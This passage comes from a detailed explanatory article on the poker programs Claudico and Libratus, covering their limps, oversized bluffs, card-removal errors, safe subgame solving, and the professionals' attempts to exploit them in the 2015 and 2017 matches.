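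The solver was therefore not used in the two hands Ganzfried describes, because one ended before the flop and the other on the turn. He suggested faster real-time computation for the earlier rounds as a promising next step, and Libratus later used it to respond to the opponent's actual bet instead of a substitute from a list of bet sizes.

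## Were Claudico's limps and oversized bluffs real leaks?

Both sides could confirm from the log files that Claudico had sometimes played as if the pot were a different size. The professionals also saw weaknesses in two of its habits. It often just called before the flop where a professional would have raised or folded, and it sometimes bet many times the size of the pot on the river. Whether these were weaknesses is harder to judge, because each may have earned the program money.

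### Limping

A limp is a call by the small blind as the first action of the hand, adding 50 chips to match the big blind and bring the pot to 200. Claudico is Latin for "I limp". Most strong players avoid limping, and Ganzfried quotes a strategy book by the professional Phil Gordon that calls it "inevitably a losing play" in every form of poker. Gordon's advice is easiest to defend at a full table, where several players behind the limper can raise. In the two-player game, the small blind has only one opponent, already has half the big blind in the pot, and acts last in every later round.

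About twenty months after the match, Les told Business Insider that Claudico had limped with too many bad hands, which revealed when it was weak. If that is right, the big blind can profit by raising almost every time. Adding 300 chips to a pot of 200 makes an immediate profit if the limper folds more than 60% of the time.

Ganzfried reports that Claudico limped close to 10% of its hands and, judging by his discussions with the players who analysed them, seems to have profited overall from doing so. *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015), a magazine article from the month after the match, similarly concluded from a preliminary look at the results that the limps had worked fairly well and the humans had not seriously exploited them. Neither source gives figures for how much the limps won or lost.

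Les and Ganzfried could both be right. Suppose that in 100 hands from the small blind a program limps with two strong hands, which win 300 chips each on average, and eight weak ones, which lose 60 each. The ten limps together earn 120 chips. But folding a weak hand loses only 50, so each weak limp loses 10 chips more than a fold would. The limps are profitable as a group even though most of them are mistakes. Together the mistakes are small, about 4 mbb/g averaged over both seats.

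A limp that loses 40 chips on average is better than a fold, so a limp can lose money and still be correct. A limp that wins 40 is a mistake if a raise with the same hand would have won 100. To find out whether Claudico limped too often, someone would have to compare each limp with Claudico's other options with the same cards, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Claudico also limped too few times for the results to show much. It limped roughly 4,000 times if Ganzfried's 10% refers to the hands where it could limp, or 8,000 if it refers to all hands. If results in those hands varied as much as in the rest of the match, the average result per limp is uncertain by at least 30 to 45 chips, nearly as much as a fold loses.

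Claudico's builders grouped similar hands in the later rounds, a common source of error, but gave every starting hand its own strategy before the flop. The value of a limp still depends on how well the program plays the rest of the hand, where the grouping did apply. Limping too many bad hands is therefore still a plausible leak, but the evidence for it is one player's account.

### Why a bet of many pots can be correct

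Human players mostly bet between half the pot and the whole pot, a much narrower range than Claudico's. Polk told Spice and Watts that betting $19,000 to win $700 "just isn't something that a person would do".

A simple model shows why a person perhaps should. It is the simplified game behind Claudico's translation rule, which Jerrod Ankenman and Bill Chen analysed as the Clairvoyance Game in their book *The Mathematics of Poker*. The first player is equally likely to hold a certain winner or a certain loser, and may bet any amount up to a stack of n into a pot of 1. The second player should call a bet of x pots with probability 1/(1 + x).

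The bettor's side works as follows. Suppose the first player bets x with every winner and with a fraction b of the losers. A caller wins 1 + x against a bluff and loses x against a winner, so calling breaks even when

b(1 + x) = x, or b = x / (1 + x).

The second player can simply fold if the first player bluffs less than this, and can profit by always calling if the first player bluffs more.

Next comes the value of the bet. With a loser, a bluff against correct calling earns the same as a check. With a winner, the bettor collects an extra x whenever the second player calls, which happens with probability 1/(1 + x). Since half the hands are winners, betting x earns

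x / (2(1 + x))

more than always checking. This grows with x, so the best bet is the whole stack. The last two rows of the table use real amounts from Claudico's match, 19,000 chips into 1,700 and 19,750 into 500.

| Bet, in pots | Losers to bluff with | How often to call | Gain over checking, in pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0.38 |
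| 11.2 | 92% | 8% | 0.46 |
| 39.5 | 98% | 2.5% | 0.49 |

Ganzfried points out that the result holds for any stack, so it would be right to bet 1,000,000 to win 1. Ganzfried later proved in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) that betting the whole stack is the first player's only equilibrium strategy. The customary pot-sized bet is therefore a mistake in this game and gives up almost half of the possible gain.

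Unlike the second player in the Clairvoyance Game, a hold'em player facing an enormous bet sometimes holds the best hand and will call. Very large bets still make sense when both players' hands vary in strength. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) describes such a game, also solved by Chen and Ankenman, in which the bettor uses every possible bet size and makes each one with exactly two hand strengths, one strong and one weak.

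Les gave Pempus (2015), in *Jason Les*, two reasons why people rarely bet this way. Online players usually start with 100 big blinds instead of the match's 200, so they seldom have that many chips left relative to the pot. People also find it hard to bluff in the right proportion and tend to drift towards too many or too few bluffs. The second column of the table shows this difficulty, since a bet of eleven times the pot requires almost as many bluffs as winning hands.

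### The three of spades

In the third problematic hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico bet all its remaining chips, around 19,000, into a pot of around 1,700. The board had three spades, and Claudico held a very weak hand with no spade. Ganzfried objects to Claudico's choice of weak hand for the bluff, not to the size of the bet or to bluffing with a weak hand.

He explains this with a board of the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. The three and two of clubs is a worthless hand here, and so is the three of spades with the two of clubs. But a player who holds the three of spades knows that the opponent can't have a flush made with the ace and three of spades, or with the king and three. Players call this effect of their own cards on the opponent's possible hands card removal, and they call a card that has this effect a blocker.

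Seventeen pairs of private cards make an ace-high or king-high flush on that board, and the three of spades rules out two of them. Those two matter because a bet of 19,000 into 1,700 needs the opponent to fold 92% of the time. Suppose the opponent has reached the river with 200 possible pairs of cards and will call only with those seventeen.

| Claudico's cards | Calling hands | Chance of a call | Average result of the bluff |
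|---|---|---|---|
| Three and two of clubs | 17 of 200 | 8.5% | about −60 chips |
| Three of spades, two of clubs | 15 of 198 | 7.6% | about +130 chips |

The same bluff loses money with one hand but makes money with the other. Card removal matters much less for a bet of 1,700. If the opponent would call it with 100 of the 200 pairs, removing two of those 100 improves the bluff by about 17 chips, compared with 190 for the all-in bet. This is why Ganzfried considers card removal most important for the biggest bets, which only a few very strong hands can call.

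Claudico could not tell the two hands apart because its endgame solver grouped hands by their chance of winning if both players showed their cards. The solver divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and grouped the hands within each interval. The calculation allowed for card removal, because it used the cards the opponent could hold given that hand. But a worthless hand almost never wins, with or without the three of spades, so both hands fell into the lowest group. Whether a bluff works depends on how often the opponent will fold, and the solver did not group hands by that.

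Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a river hand in which their program held a ten and an eight. The hand had no chance against the opponent's likely cards and fell into the lowest of 35 groups. The solver had nine options, from checking to betting everything, and its solution was to check 74% of the time and otherwise bet between two-thirds of the pot and twice the pot. The program would have used the same percentages for every other hand in that group, regardless of suits.

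### How the players caught the bluffs

The professionals used the same effect against Claudico. Les told Pempus that Claudico would bet as if it had the best possible flush when Les himself held the card that flush required. He then knew Claudico did not have it, so he could call with a fairly weak hand. He said the players won some very big pots this way. They also bluffed when they held such cards, but he said catching Claudico's bluffs was "the big deal".

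A made-up example shows how much such a card can be worth. Suppose the board has three spades without the ace, and Claudico bets 19,750 into a pot of 500. It bets this way with nine flushes that contain the ace of spades, eleven other strong hands, and twenty bluffs, none of which contains that ace. An opponent whose cards rule out none of these hands faces twenty strong hands and twenty bluffs, and gains 250 chips on average by calling. An opponent who holds the ace of spades rules out the nine flushes, so they face eleven strong hands and twenty bluffs, and gain about 6,000 on average by calling.

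Bluffing with different cards would fix this without reducing the number of bluffs. If nine of the twenty bluffs had contained the ace of spades, an opponent holding that ace would face eleven strong hands and eleven bluffs, and a call would be worth 250 again. According to *Poker Pros School Computer on No-Limit Texas Hold'em*, Sandholm said after the match that Claudico made every bet size with a balanced set of good and bad hands. Les also admired the balance. They were describing the number of bluffs, which can be right even when the choice of cards is wrong.

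In *Humans Out-Play an AI at Texas Hold 'Em*, Les described one of these giant bluffs as "writing a check it can't quite cash". But he told Pempus that the all-in bets were a good strategy overall and that Claudico's river play was hard to play against, even though the players caught many bluffs.

### The builders remove the large bets

During the match, Claudico's builders concluded, as the players did, that its large bets did not properly account for card removal, so they took those bets out of the endgame solver and kept the smaller ones. Polk later told Ganzfried that the flawed large bets had been a significant weakness in Claudico's otherwise strong river play.

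Yet the large bets were profitable for as long as Claudico used them, if Kim's account of the players' analysis is right. Ganzfried writes that he is still curious how the program would have done if it had kept them.

Kim's remark is weak evidence about the size of that profit, since nobody has published the number of bets or the amount won. A few large pots could have decided the total. If opponents called twenty such bets and each call was equally likely to win or lose 20,000 chips, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 89,000 chips. The professionals won less in the second half, which might suggest that removing the bets helped, but the builders were also trying out different versions of other components, so the score cannot settle the question.

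If Kim was right, the profit does not show that the card-removal error was harmless. Claudico made its large bets with strong hands as well as bluffs, and the strong hands could have earned more than the badly chosen bluffs lost. Removing the bets stopped the leak but also gave up whatever the strong hands had been earning. It would have been better to keep the bets and choose better bluffs, but the grouping method could not do that during the match. Ganzfried names card removal as one of the two most important areas for improvement.

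The players' impressions were also a poor guide to the total. When a bluff of 19,000 into 1,700 fails, everyone sees the cards and the caller wins a huge pot. When it succeeds, the opponent folds and Claudico collects 1,700 chips without showing its cards. Eleven successes win back almost all of what one failure loses, but players remember the failure and discuss it at night. They had to add up the results to learn that the bets had made money.

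The players' complaint about the bluffs was therefore correct, even though the bets were probably profitable. Their complaint about the limps may or may not have been correct, because nobody has shown which hands Claudico should have folded or raised instead. A type of play contains a leak if a better version of it would have earned more, and the total won or lost on it doesn't show whether one would have.

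Claudico's builders kept very large bets in Libratus. Sandholm and Brown (2017) wrote in *Science AMA Series* that it bet from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, and that choosing the right size was one of its main advantages over human players.

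## What did Libratus leave for the professionals to attack?

Like Claudico, Libratus followed a stored strategy before the flop and on the flop, rounding any bet size not in that strategy to one that was. From the turn onwards, it computed a new strategy during play for the actual pot and every possible pair of private cards, and recomputed it after each opposing bet. This dealt with the causes of Claudico's king-ten fold and badly chosen bluffs, so players were more likely to find weaknesses before the turn.

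### The blueprint

Brown and Sandholm call the stored strategy the blueprint. It covers a reduced version of the whole game, with about 10^12 decision points instead of 10^161. In *Libratus*, a short paper on the system, they report that computing it took about 6 million core hours, or nearly 700 years on a single processor core.

The blueprint has no card abstraction on the preflop and flop, so each hand has its own strategy there. It sorts the 55 million possible turn hands into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion possible river hands into 1.25 million, an average of about 1,900 hands per river group. Claudico's grouping of hands led directly to bad bluffs, but Libratus used the turn and river parts of its blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth, not to choose its actions.

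The builders based most of the bet sizes on the ones earlier strong programs had used most often, and used an optimisation algorithm to choose some of the sizes for the first few actions. They listed more sizes for the opponent than for Libratus, because every size missing from the opponent's list causes a rounding error.

The program computed the blueprint by playing simulated hands against itself and keeping a running total, called regret, for each action. Suppose it can fold, call or raise, and currently chooses each a third of the time. If folding would earn 0 chips, calling 300 and raising 60, the average is 120. The regrets then change by −120, +180 and −60, and the program calls more often the next time. Over many hands, the average regret shrinks towards zero and the average strategy gets closer to an equilibrium of the reduced game. The builders made this about three times faster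 by mostly skipping actions with very negative regret.

Libratus's weak point was the way it rounded bet sizes. In an example Brown gave Pempus for *Poker Bot That Dominated Humans In Heads-Up Could Soon Win At Six-Max*, Libratus's list of opening raises contained 2, 2.5 and 3 times the big blind, and the program treated a raise to 2.75 as a raise to 3. If the big blind is 100 chips, the player in that position must add 175 chips to call a raise to 275, which makes a pot of 550. Without further betting, the call needs to win 31.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% against a raise to 300. A program that rounds up will fold a few hands it should call with, and it will play the flop as if the pot were 50 chips bigger than it is.

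That is a much smaller mistake than Claudico's, but the opponent can cause it in every hand they play as dealer, which is half of all hands, and they lose almost nothing by trying. Rounding also makes the blueprint's estimates of hand values on the turn slightly wrong.

### Why the turn cannot be solved on its own

A program that recomputes its strategy on the turn has to decide which hands the opponent might hold. Claudico's river solver did this unsafely, by relying on the stored strategy. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show what can go wrong.

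Ann sees how a fair coin has landed and Bob does not. Ann can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails. Or she can play on and let Bob guess the side, in which case she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong. If Bob guesses heads with probability p, playing on earns Ann an average of 1 − 2p dollars with heads and 2p − 1 dollars with tails.

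Bob's best choice is to guess heads with probability 1/4. Playing on then earns Ann $0.50 with heads and loses her $0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so she averages zero. Bob can't work out this probability from the guessing game alone, because it depends on what Ann gets for selling. If tails sold for $0.50 and heads lost $0.50, it would be 3/4.

Bob might have a poor stored strategy in which he guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and gives up the remaining quarter, paying Ann $1 whenever he gives up. Ann's stored strategy is to play on with three-quarters of her heads and half of her tails. From those frequencies, an unsafe solver calculates a 60% chance of heads when Ann plays on, so it has Bob guess heads every time. Ann can respond by selling every head and playing on with every tail. She then averages $0.75, compared with the $0.50 she could have won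 against Bob's stored strategy.

### Giving the opponent a way out

Libratus avoided this by solving what Brown and Sandholm call an augmented subgame. A subgame is everything that can still happen after a given sequence of bets and public cards. The augmented version adds a choice at the start:

1. The opponent receives a random hand. Libratus receives a hand drawn according to how often its own strategy would have reached this point with each hand.
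2. The opponent may take a fixed payoff, which ends the game at once. The payoff is the blueprint's estimate of what that hand is worth to the opponent here.
3. Otherwise the opponent enters the new, more detailed subgame, and play continues to the end of the hand.

The solver computes an equilibrium of this larger game, and Libratus plays its side of the solution. The opponent can choose to enter only with hands that would do well, so a strategy that beats the expected hands but loses heavily to the others scores poorly.

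In Coin Toss, Ann's fixed payoffs are what she could win by playing on against Bob's stored strategy: $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Any p from 1/2 to 3/4 keeps her winnings at or below these amounts. One method, Maxmargin, picks the strategy that makes the smallest reduction in the opponent's winnings, across all possible hands, as large as possible. Here it chooses p = 5/8, which lowers Ann's winnings by $0.25 with either side of the coin.

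| How Bob chooses | Guesses heads | Most Ann can average |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strategy | 50% (gives up 25%) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin, payoffs from the stored strategy | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin, payoffs from correct play | 25% | $0 |

The last two rows differ only in the fixed payoffs. Earlier safe methods set these to the most that the opponent could win against the stored strategy. This guarantees a result no worse than that strategy but makes play overly cautious. Libratus instead used estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played well. In Coin Toss, if these estimates are perfectly accurate ($0.50 and −$0.50), the only solution is the correct one.

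Libratus also used the opponent's earlier mistakes. A player who reaches the turn with a seven and a two of different suits has already lost money by not folding them. The solver can raise that hand's fixed payoff by the amount lost, letting the hand do somewhat better in the subgame as long as reaching the turn with it remains a mistake. This lets Libratus defend better against the hands a sensible opponent would hold.

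### What the theorem guarantees

Using estimates means giving up the older guarantee, and Brown and Sandholm prove a different one. Let s\* be the least exploitable strategy that Libratus could reach by changing its play only in the subgames it solves. Suppose that, for every opposing hand and every subgame, the estimated value is within Δ of what the hand could really earn against s\*. Then solving the subgames with the Maxmargin method, using these estimates, gives

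exploitability ≤ exploitability of s\* + 2Δ.

The factor of two arises because the error counts twice. The strategy s\* holds every opposing hand to at most Δ above its estimate, so the solver can find a strategy that does the same. The estimate itself may be up to Δ too high, so a hand can earn at most 2Δ more than it should.

The theorem assumes that the solver finds the strategy with the best worst case. Solving the subgame without abstraction ensures this, but Libratus did so only for cards, not for bet sizes. The bound also allows for much more damage than is likely. It guarantees that the extra exploitability stays below 50 mbb/g, or 5 chips a hand, only if every estimate is within 2.5 chips, even in pots of thousands. In practice many of the errors would matter little, because most subgames come up rarely.

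For a player looking for leaks, the more important limit is that the theorem's comparison is with s\*, which contains every error Libratus makes preflop and on the flop. The theorem doesn't show how large those errors are or guarantee that the new strategy is at least as good as the blueprint. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm calls using the opponent's mistakes "totally safe", meaning no worse than the blueprint. That is true when the fixed payoffs are exact, but when they are estimates, the result can in theory be worse.

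There is some evidence that the estimates were good. In a two-round version of no-limit hold'em, small enough to solve, Brown and Sandholm found that the player in the better seat wins about 37 mbb/g under perfect play. They then solved an abstraction 0.02% as large. Its strategy for the better seat lost 21 mbb/g to a best response, but the abstraction estimated that seat's value at 35 mbb/g. So a blueprint can estimate a position's value well even when its strategy is poor. However, this estimate was a single average for the whole game, and the theorem requires an accurate value for every hand.

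### A computed answer to each bet

The same construction handles unlisted bets. Suppose the pot is 1,000 on the turn, the list contains bets of 500 and 1,000, and the opponent bets 750. Libratus builds a subgame that starts after the 750 bet. The fixed payoff for each opposing hand is the value of its best listed action. If a hand would earn 300 by betting 500 and 340 by betting 1,000, its payoff is 340. The solver looks for one set of replies that keeps every hand from earning more than its fixed payoff. To the extent that the estimates are accurate, an opponent gains nothing by choosing an unlisted size.

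If the opponent bets again, Libratus solves again from that point. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving, and DeepStack, a rival program, used a similar method. In practice, Libratus solved a new subgame after every opposing bet on the turn and river, whether or not its precomputed strategy included that bet size.

Brown told Pempus that starting on the turn took about 1,000 times as much computation as Claudico's approach, because nearly 50 different river cards could follow and there were more betting sequences. Libratus used 50 machines of a Pittsburgh supercomputer for each game. It solved earlier than the turn only when no more bets or raises were possible, such as when it faced an all-in bet before the flop. Claudico folded ace-four in that kind of situation and king-ten on the turn, so Libratus would have computed a fresh answer for both decisions.

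Libratus also varied its bet sizes. When it first solved a subgame in a hand, it raised or lowered all its bets by a random percentage between 0 and 8, and kept that change for the rest of the hand. A bet that would normally be 1,000 chips could be anything from 920 to 1,080. This didn't fix any weaknesses in its strategy, but it slowed the professionals' search for patterns because they kept facing new sizes and couldn't easily collect many examples of one bet.

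### Tests in games small enough to measure

Brown and Sandholm could not compute the exploitability of these methods in the full game, so they used smaller versions of hold'em with two or three betting rounds. In their first experiment, both players had only two bet sizes, so the comparison did not involve any other bets. The program played a blueprint until the last betting round, then either continued with it or solved the rest of the game once. The results show exploitability in mbb/g, where lower is better.

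| Game | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large, two rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving reduced exploitability at least fourfold in every game. Unsafe solving did best in the small game, but in the large two-round game it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

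The figures for the small game are probably ten times too high. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving* reports 9.128, 0.5514 and 2.258 for the same experiment, the same digits with the decimal point one place to the left. The lower figures also fit better with that paper's results for coarser card groupings. The comparison between methods is the same either way.

That paper also shows that unsafe solving failed without warning. Brown and Sandholm ran the large two-round game with three blueprints, each sorting the nearly 1.3 million possible flop hands into a different number of groups.

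| Groups of hands on the flop | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 49.3 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving worked well with the two cruder blueprints and failed only with the best one, so a builder who had tested it on a coarse version of the game would have had good reason to trust it. Brown and Sandholm give no detailed explanation and treat the result as an example of how much the method's performance varies.

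The second experiment tested responses to bets that a player's strategy did not cover. In a two-round game with no card abstraction, one player could bet half the pot, three-quarters of the pot or the whole pot, but the other player's strategy covered only half and whole. When that player responded to a three-quarters bet with the pseudo-harmonic rule, as Claudico did, exploitability was 1,465 mbb/g. It was 119 mbb/g with nested safe solving and 148 mbb/g with nested unsafe solving.

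A single bet size missing between two listed ones was thus enough to make the rounded strategy about twice as bad in the full game as folding every hand. But exploitability assumes an opponent who plays a best response, so 1,465 is not an estimate of what Claudico lost to its rounding, or of what Libratus could lose on the flop, where its list of bet sizes was much denser.

### Against the previous champion

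For the full game, the builders had to rely on matches. They played Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program from the year before, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with rare actions removed on the turn and river | +18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, Libratus betting only sizes on Baby Tartanian8's list | +59 ± 28 |
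| Full nested solving | +63 ± 28 |

Libratus's blueprint alone was no better than Baby Tartanian8, the old champion, so nearly all of the improvement came from solving during play. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/g.

These matches, like Claudico's tests against other programs, provide little information about leaks. For example, removing rare actions raised the score against Baby Tartanian8, but Brown and Sandholm point out that it also makes a program more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They left the step out on the turn and river, and used a more robust form of it on the first two rounds.

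In the third row's match, Libratus used only bet sizes from Baby Tartanian8's list, so the older program never had to round a bet. Letting Libratus choose its own sizes added 4 mbb/g, far less than the margin of error. The huge effect of rounding in the small game did not appear here, probably because Libratus was not trying to exploit the way Baby Tartanian8 rounded.

Brown told Pempus that Libratus had also beaten Claudico, by about 100 to 120 mbb/g in the builders' tests. The professionals had beaten Claudico by 92, a little less, so he expected Libratus to have only a small edge over them. He said later that the builders had underestimated how much of the professionals' margin came from exploiting Claudico. He thought "a big chunk" of that margin came from raising when Claudico limped. This contradicts Ganzfried's account, in which the limps had made money, and Brown gave no figures to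 settle the matter.

### The openings that remained

Preflop and flop bet sizes were the most accessible target. Every hand begins in these early rounds, the blueprint didn't change during a day's play, and the opponent could bet a size it didn't include at any time. Libratus added some of the missing sizes overnight, so such a weakness might not last the whole match.

Libratus had a less obvious potential weakness on the turn. It used safe solving for most of its decisions there, but used unsafe solving once, when it first reached the turn. Brown and Sandholm say unsafe solving often works well and needs less stored information. However, it meant the first turn strategy was computed as if the opponent had arrived with the blueprint's mixture of hands. Someone who called on the flop with far more strong hands than the blueprint did would therefore face a strategy designed for a weaker range.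 To profit, they would have to deviate from equilibrium on the flop over many hands without losing more there than they won later.

The error could also last beyond that first decision. In nested solving, each new strategy becomes the basis for the next one, so a later safe solution may depend on values from the unsafe one. The experiments with smaller games show that a single unsafe step can do little harm or a lot, but they don't show which it did in the full game.

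Libratus's own bet sizes were another possible source of loss. It had solved the card-removal problem by treating every hand separately, so Brown thought there was nothing left to gain there but perhaps something to gain in how it chose its bet sizes. A bet slightly too small or too large for a given hand loses money even if the opponent cannot see the mistake. Such an error would be harder for players to detect than a wrong fold, since they would have to know the better size.

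The professionals could also look for and use patterns in how long Libratus took to act, although Sandholm and Brown had agreed that Libratus would ignore the humans' timing. They probably had little to find. The solver computes a strategy for all the hands Libratus could hold, so the time it takes should depend on the public cards and the betting, not on the cards Libratus actually held.

Nobody knew how much all these openings were worth together. Shortly after the match, Brown told Pempus that methods for calculating the distance from equilibrium existed but took an enormous amount of computation, and that nobody had applied them to Libratus. He guessed that a perfect player would beat it by about 150 mbb/g, but said the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 500.

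A best response to Libratus would win at least as much as that perfect player, and possibly far more, so even if Brown was right, Libratus's exploitability would be at least 150 mbb/g.

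## How did the professionals probe Libratus in 2017?

Jason Les and Dong Kim, who had both played Claudico, returned to the Rivers Casino on 11 January 2017 with two new teammates, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Pempus reported that betting sites gave odds of 4-to-1 or 5-to-1 against Libratus. The professionals searched for weaknesses every night, and several times they believed they had found one. By 30 January, Libratus had won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands, or 147 mbb/g.

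### Format and prize money

Each professional played about 1,500 hands a day on two tables at once, for a total of 30,000. The organisers again dealt mirrored cards to pairs of players and reset the stacks after every hand. According to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*, the players arrived before 11 a.m. and often worked past 10 p.m.

The four players divided a $200,000 prize pool whether or not they beat Libratus, under the same scheme as in 2015 but with larger sums. Brown and Sandholm write that each player received at least $20,000 and that the scores decided how the four shared the other $120,000. An early report by Pempus said that each player stood to win $50,000 for beating the machine, but that was only the average share.

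*Libratus Poker Reddit* lists individual scores that add up exactly to the team's total. The payments below come from applying the 2015 formula to those scores. They agree with the figures in Aupperlee's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, which are about $75,000 for first place and $20,000 for last.

| Player | Chips | mbb/g | Payment by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | −85,649 | −29 | $74,300 |
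| Daniel McAulay | −277,657 | −93 | $61,200 |
| Jimmy Chou | −522,857 | −174 | $44,400 |
| Jason Les | −880,087 | −293 | $20,000 |

Much of the gap between Les's and Kim's results probably came from the cards, so Les did not necessarily play ten times worse. The Verge's *The poker-playing AI is getting smarter and the humans are getting tired* describes a hand in which Kim held the cards that Libratus had played against Les, so the two were mirrored partners. If the pairs stayed the same throughout, Les and Kim together lost 161 mbb/g and McAulay and Chou lost 133, so the two pairs did about equally badly.

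### The score from day to day

Libratus led from the start. TechCentral.ie's *AI system beating human poker players at 20-day tournament* (2017) gives its lead as a little over 74,000 chips after the first day and more than twice that after the second. The table combines later scores from several reports. Its last column gives Libratus's win rate since the previous row or, for the first row, since the start of the match.

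| Date | Hands played | Humans' deficit | Libratus's win rate, mbb/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 23,340 | 159,288 | +68 |
| 16 January | about 28,000 | 50,500 | about −230 |
| 19 January | 49,240 | 459,154 | about +190 |
| 21 January | about 56,700 | 693,531 | about +310 |
| 25 January | just over 80,000 | about 750,000 | about +25 |
| 30 January | 120,000 | 1,766,250 | about +250 |

IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker* gives the exact figure for 15 January, and Card Player's *Poker Pros Climbing Out Of The Hole In Heads-Up Battle Against Machine* gives the figure for 16 January. Spice and Allen's *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (2017) reports the score after the ninth day, and Slashdot's *An AI Is Finally Trouncing The World's Best Poker Players* reports the score just before the midpoint.

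The humans had two good stretches. On 16 January, the sixth day, they won back about 109,000 chips and came close to drawing level. Card Player's *Humans On Small Upswing Versus Poker Bot* reported that they won nearly 100,000 in one day a week later, and between the midpoint and 25 January they almost held their own. But they lost heavily on 26 January, going from almost a million chips behind that morning to 1,194,402 behind that night. Kim, until then the only player ahead, wrote on Twitter that he had lost all his winnings that day.

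Les told Card Player around this time that the bot "plays better every single day". The score gives only weak support for that. Libratus won 122 mbb/g up to 21 January and 169 mbb/g afterwards. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for the whole match, which implies a 95% margin of error of about 80 mbb/g on the final result. The margin on the difference between two halves is about twice that, far more than the observed difference of 47 mbb/g.

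The last few days are poor evidence of how the players searched for leaks. Kim told Engadget (*How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*, 2017) that he had played "really bad" on the eighteenth day, when he was upset and made many big mistakes. By then the players planned to rush through the remaining hands. They began the final day more than 1.5 million chips behind with 4,200 hands to play, according to Card Player's *Poker Bot Extends Already Huge Lead Going Into Final Day Of Contest*, and lost up to a quarter of a million more. Michael Bowling questioned in New Equipment Digest whether people are at their best after playing continuously for nearly a month.

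### What the players could see at night

Les told Pempus in the first days that he was playing nothing like he normally did. "I'm trying to beat the bot," he said. In the evenings, the players went through the day's hands together, using records from Carnegie Mellon. The prize formula still gave each of them a reason to keep discoveries private, but as in 2015 they ignored that incentive, and Chou said they shared notes and tips every day.

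Mirrored cards made comparing notes more useful than it would be after an ordinary match. In the mirrored hand, Kim held the cards Libratus had held against Les, so the two partners could work out what Libratus had folded or bluffed with.

The hand in The Verge shows how this worked. Les had a pair of tens. The first three shared cards were a king, a nine and a four, two of them clubs, and more betting followed. Neither of the last two shared cards was a club. Libratus then bet all its chips, and Les folded. In the mirrored hand, Kim held the cards Libratus had held against Les, the seven and three of clubs. Libratus had therefore been drawing to a flush, missed it, and bluffed with a hand that would almost certainly have lost if called. Against Kim, Libratus bet its tens hard early in the hand and Kim folded, so Libratus won both copies.

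A single bluff is not evidence of a weakness, since a balanced strategy has to bluff with some hands. To judge whether Libratus bluffed too often or with the wrong cards, the players had to collect many similar hands, which they could not do during the day. Online professionals normally use a heads-up display, software that shows statistics about an opponent next to the table, but the players did not have one in Pittsburgh. Without the numbers, McAulay told Engadget, "you don't know if you're being paranoid or not", for example when wondering whether Libratus was folding less than before. The players kept telling one another to play on as planned until they could look at the sample that night, which McAulay said cost them a lot of money.

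The time Libratus took to act probably gave the professionals little help. New Equipment Digest reports that Libratus was slowest in small pots, because more chips remained to be bet and the solver had more possibilities to consider. Les complained that the waiting made the days longer.

### Reraising every hand

The players' best-founded hope was that Libratus would misplay against some bet sizes. Les and Kim had seen Claudico respond badly to unusual sizes. Such bets could work against Libratus only before or on the flop, where it still rounded bet sizes. The players described one such attempt in detail.

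On the night of 16 January, after their best day, all four agreed to three-bet every hand. A three-bet before the flop is a reraise, so called because the big blind counts as the first bet and the opening raise as the second. Les said they had reason to believe one specific size of three-bet would work well against the program, and that they "just fired off all day doing that". Kim called it a crazy strategy that they would never use online. Les did not tell Engadget what the size was or why it had looked promising.

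An example shows how often Libratus had to fold for the plan to work. In one hand that Card Player reported, Libratus opened with a raise to 250. Suppose the player in the big blind reraises to 900, which adds 800 chips to win the 350 already in the pot. The reraise makes an immediate profit with any two cards if Libratus folds more than 70% of the time. An equilibrium opponent does not fold that often, because then the player in the big blind would never fold to a raise.

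The players were therefore relying on Libratus making a mistake. If it rounded 900 up to 1,000, for example, it would need a 37.5% chance of winning to call instead of 36.1%, so it would fold a few hands too many. But the plan also meant reraising with every hand, including very bad ones. Suppose that 40 of every 100 hands in the big blind should fold, that folding costs 100 chips, and that reraising with those hands costs 200 on average. The plan then loses an extra 200 mbb/g averaged over both seats, and the players were unlikely to win that back from a rounding error of this size.

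The attack backfired. The humans lost about 409,000 chips over the three days from 17 to 19 January, though the reported scores do not isolate the day of the attack. Les and Kim said they had also been unlucky.

Engadget attributes the failure of such attacks to Libratus's overnight repairs. Those repairs cannot explain a loss on the first day of the attack unless the players had already used the same bet size often enough for the program to add it on an earlier night. They may have, since they must have based their belief in the weakness on some hands. It is equally possible that the weakness never existed. All four players also changed their strategy at once, which gave them four times as much data on the new line but left nobody playing the old way for comparison.

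### Weaknesses that disappeared

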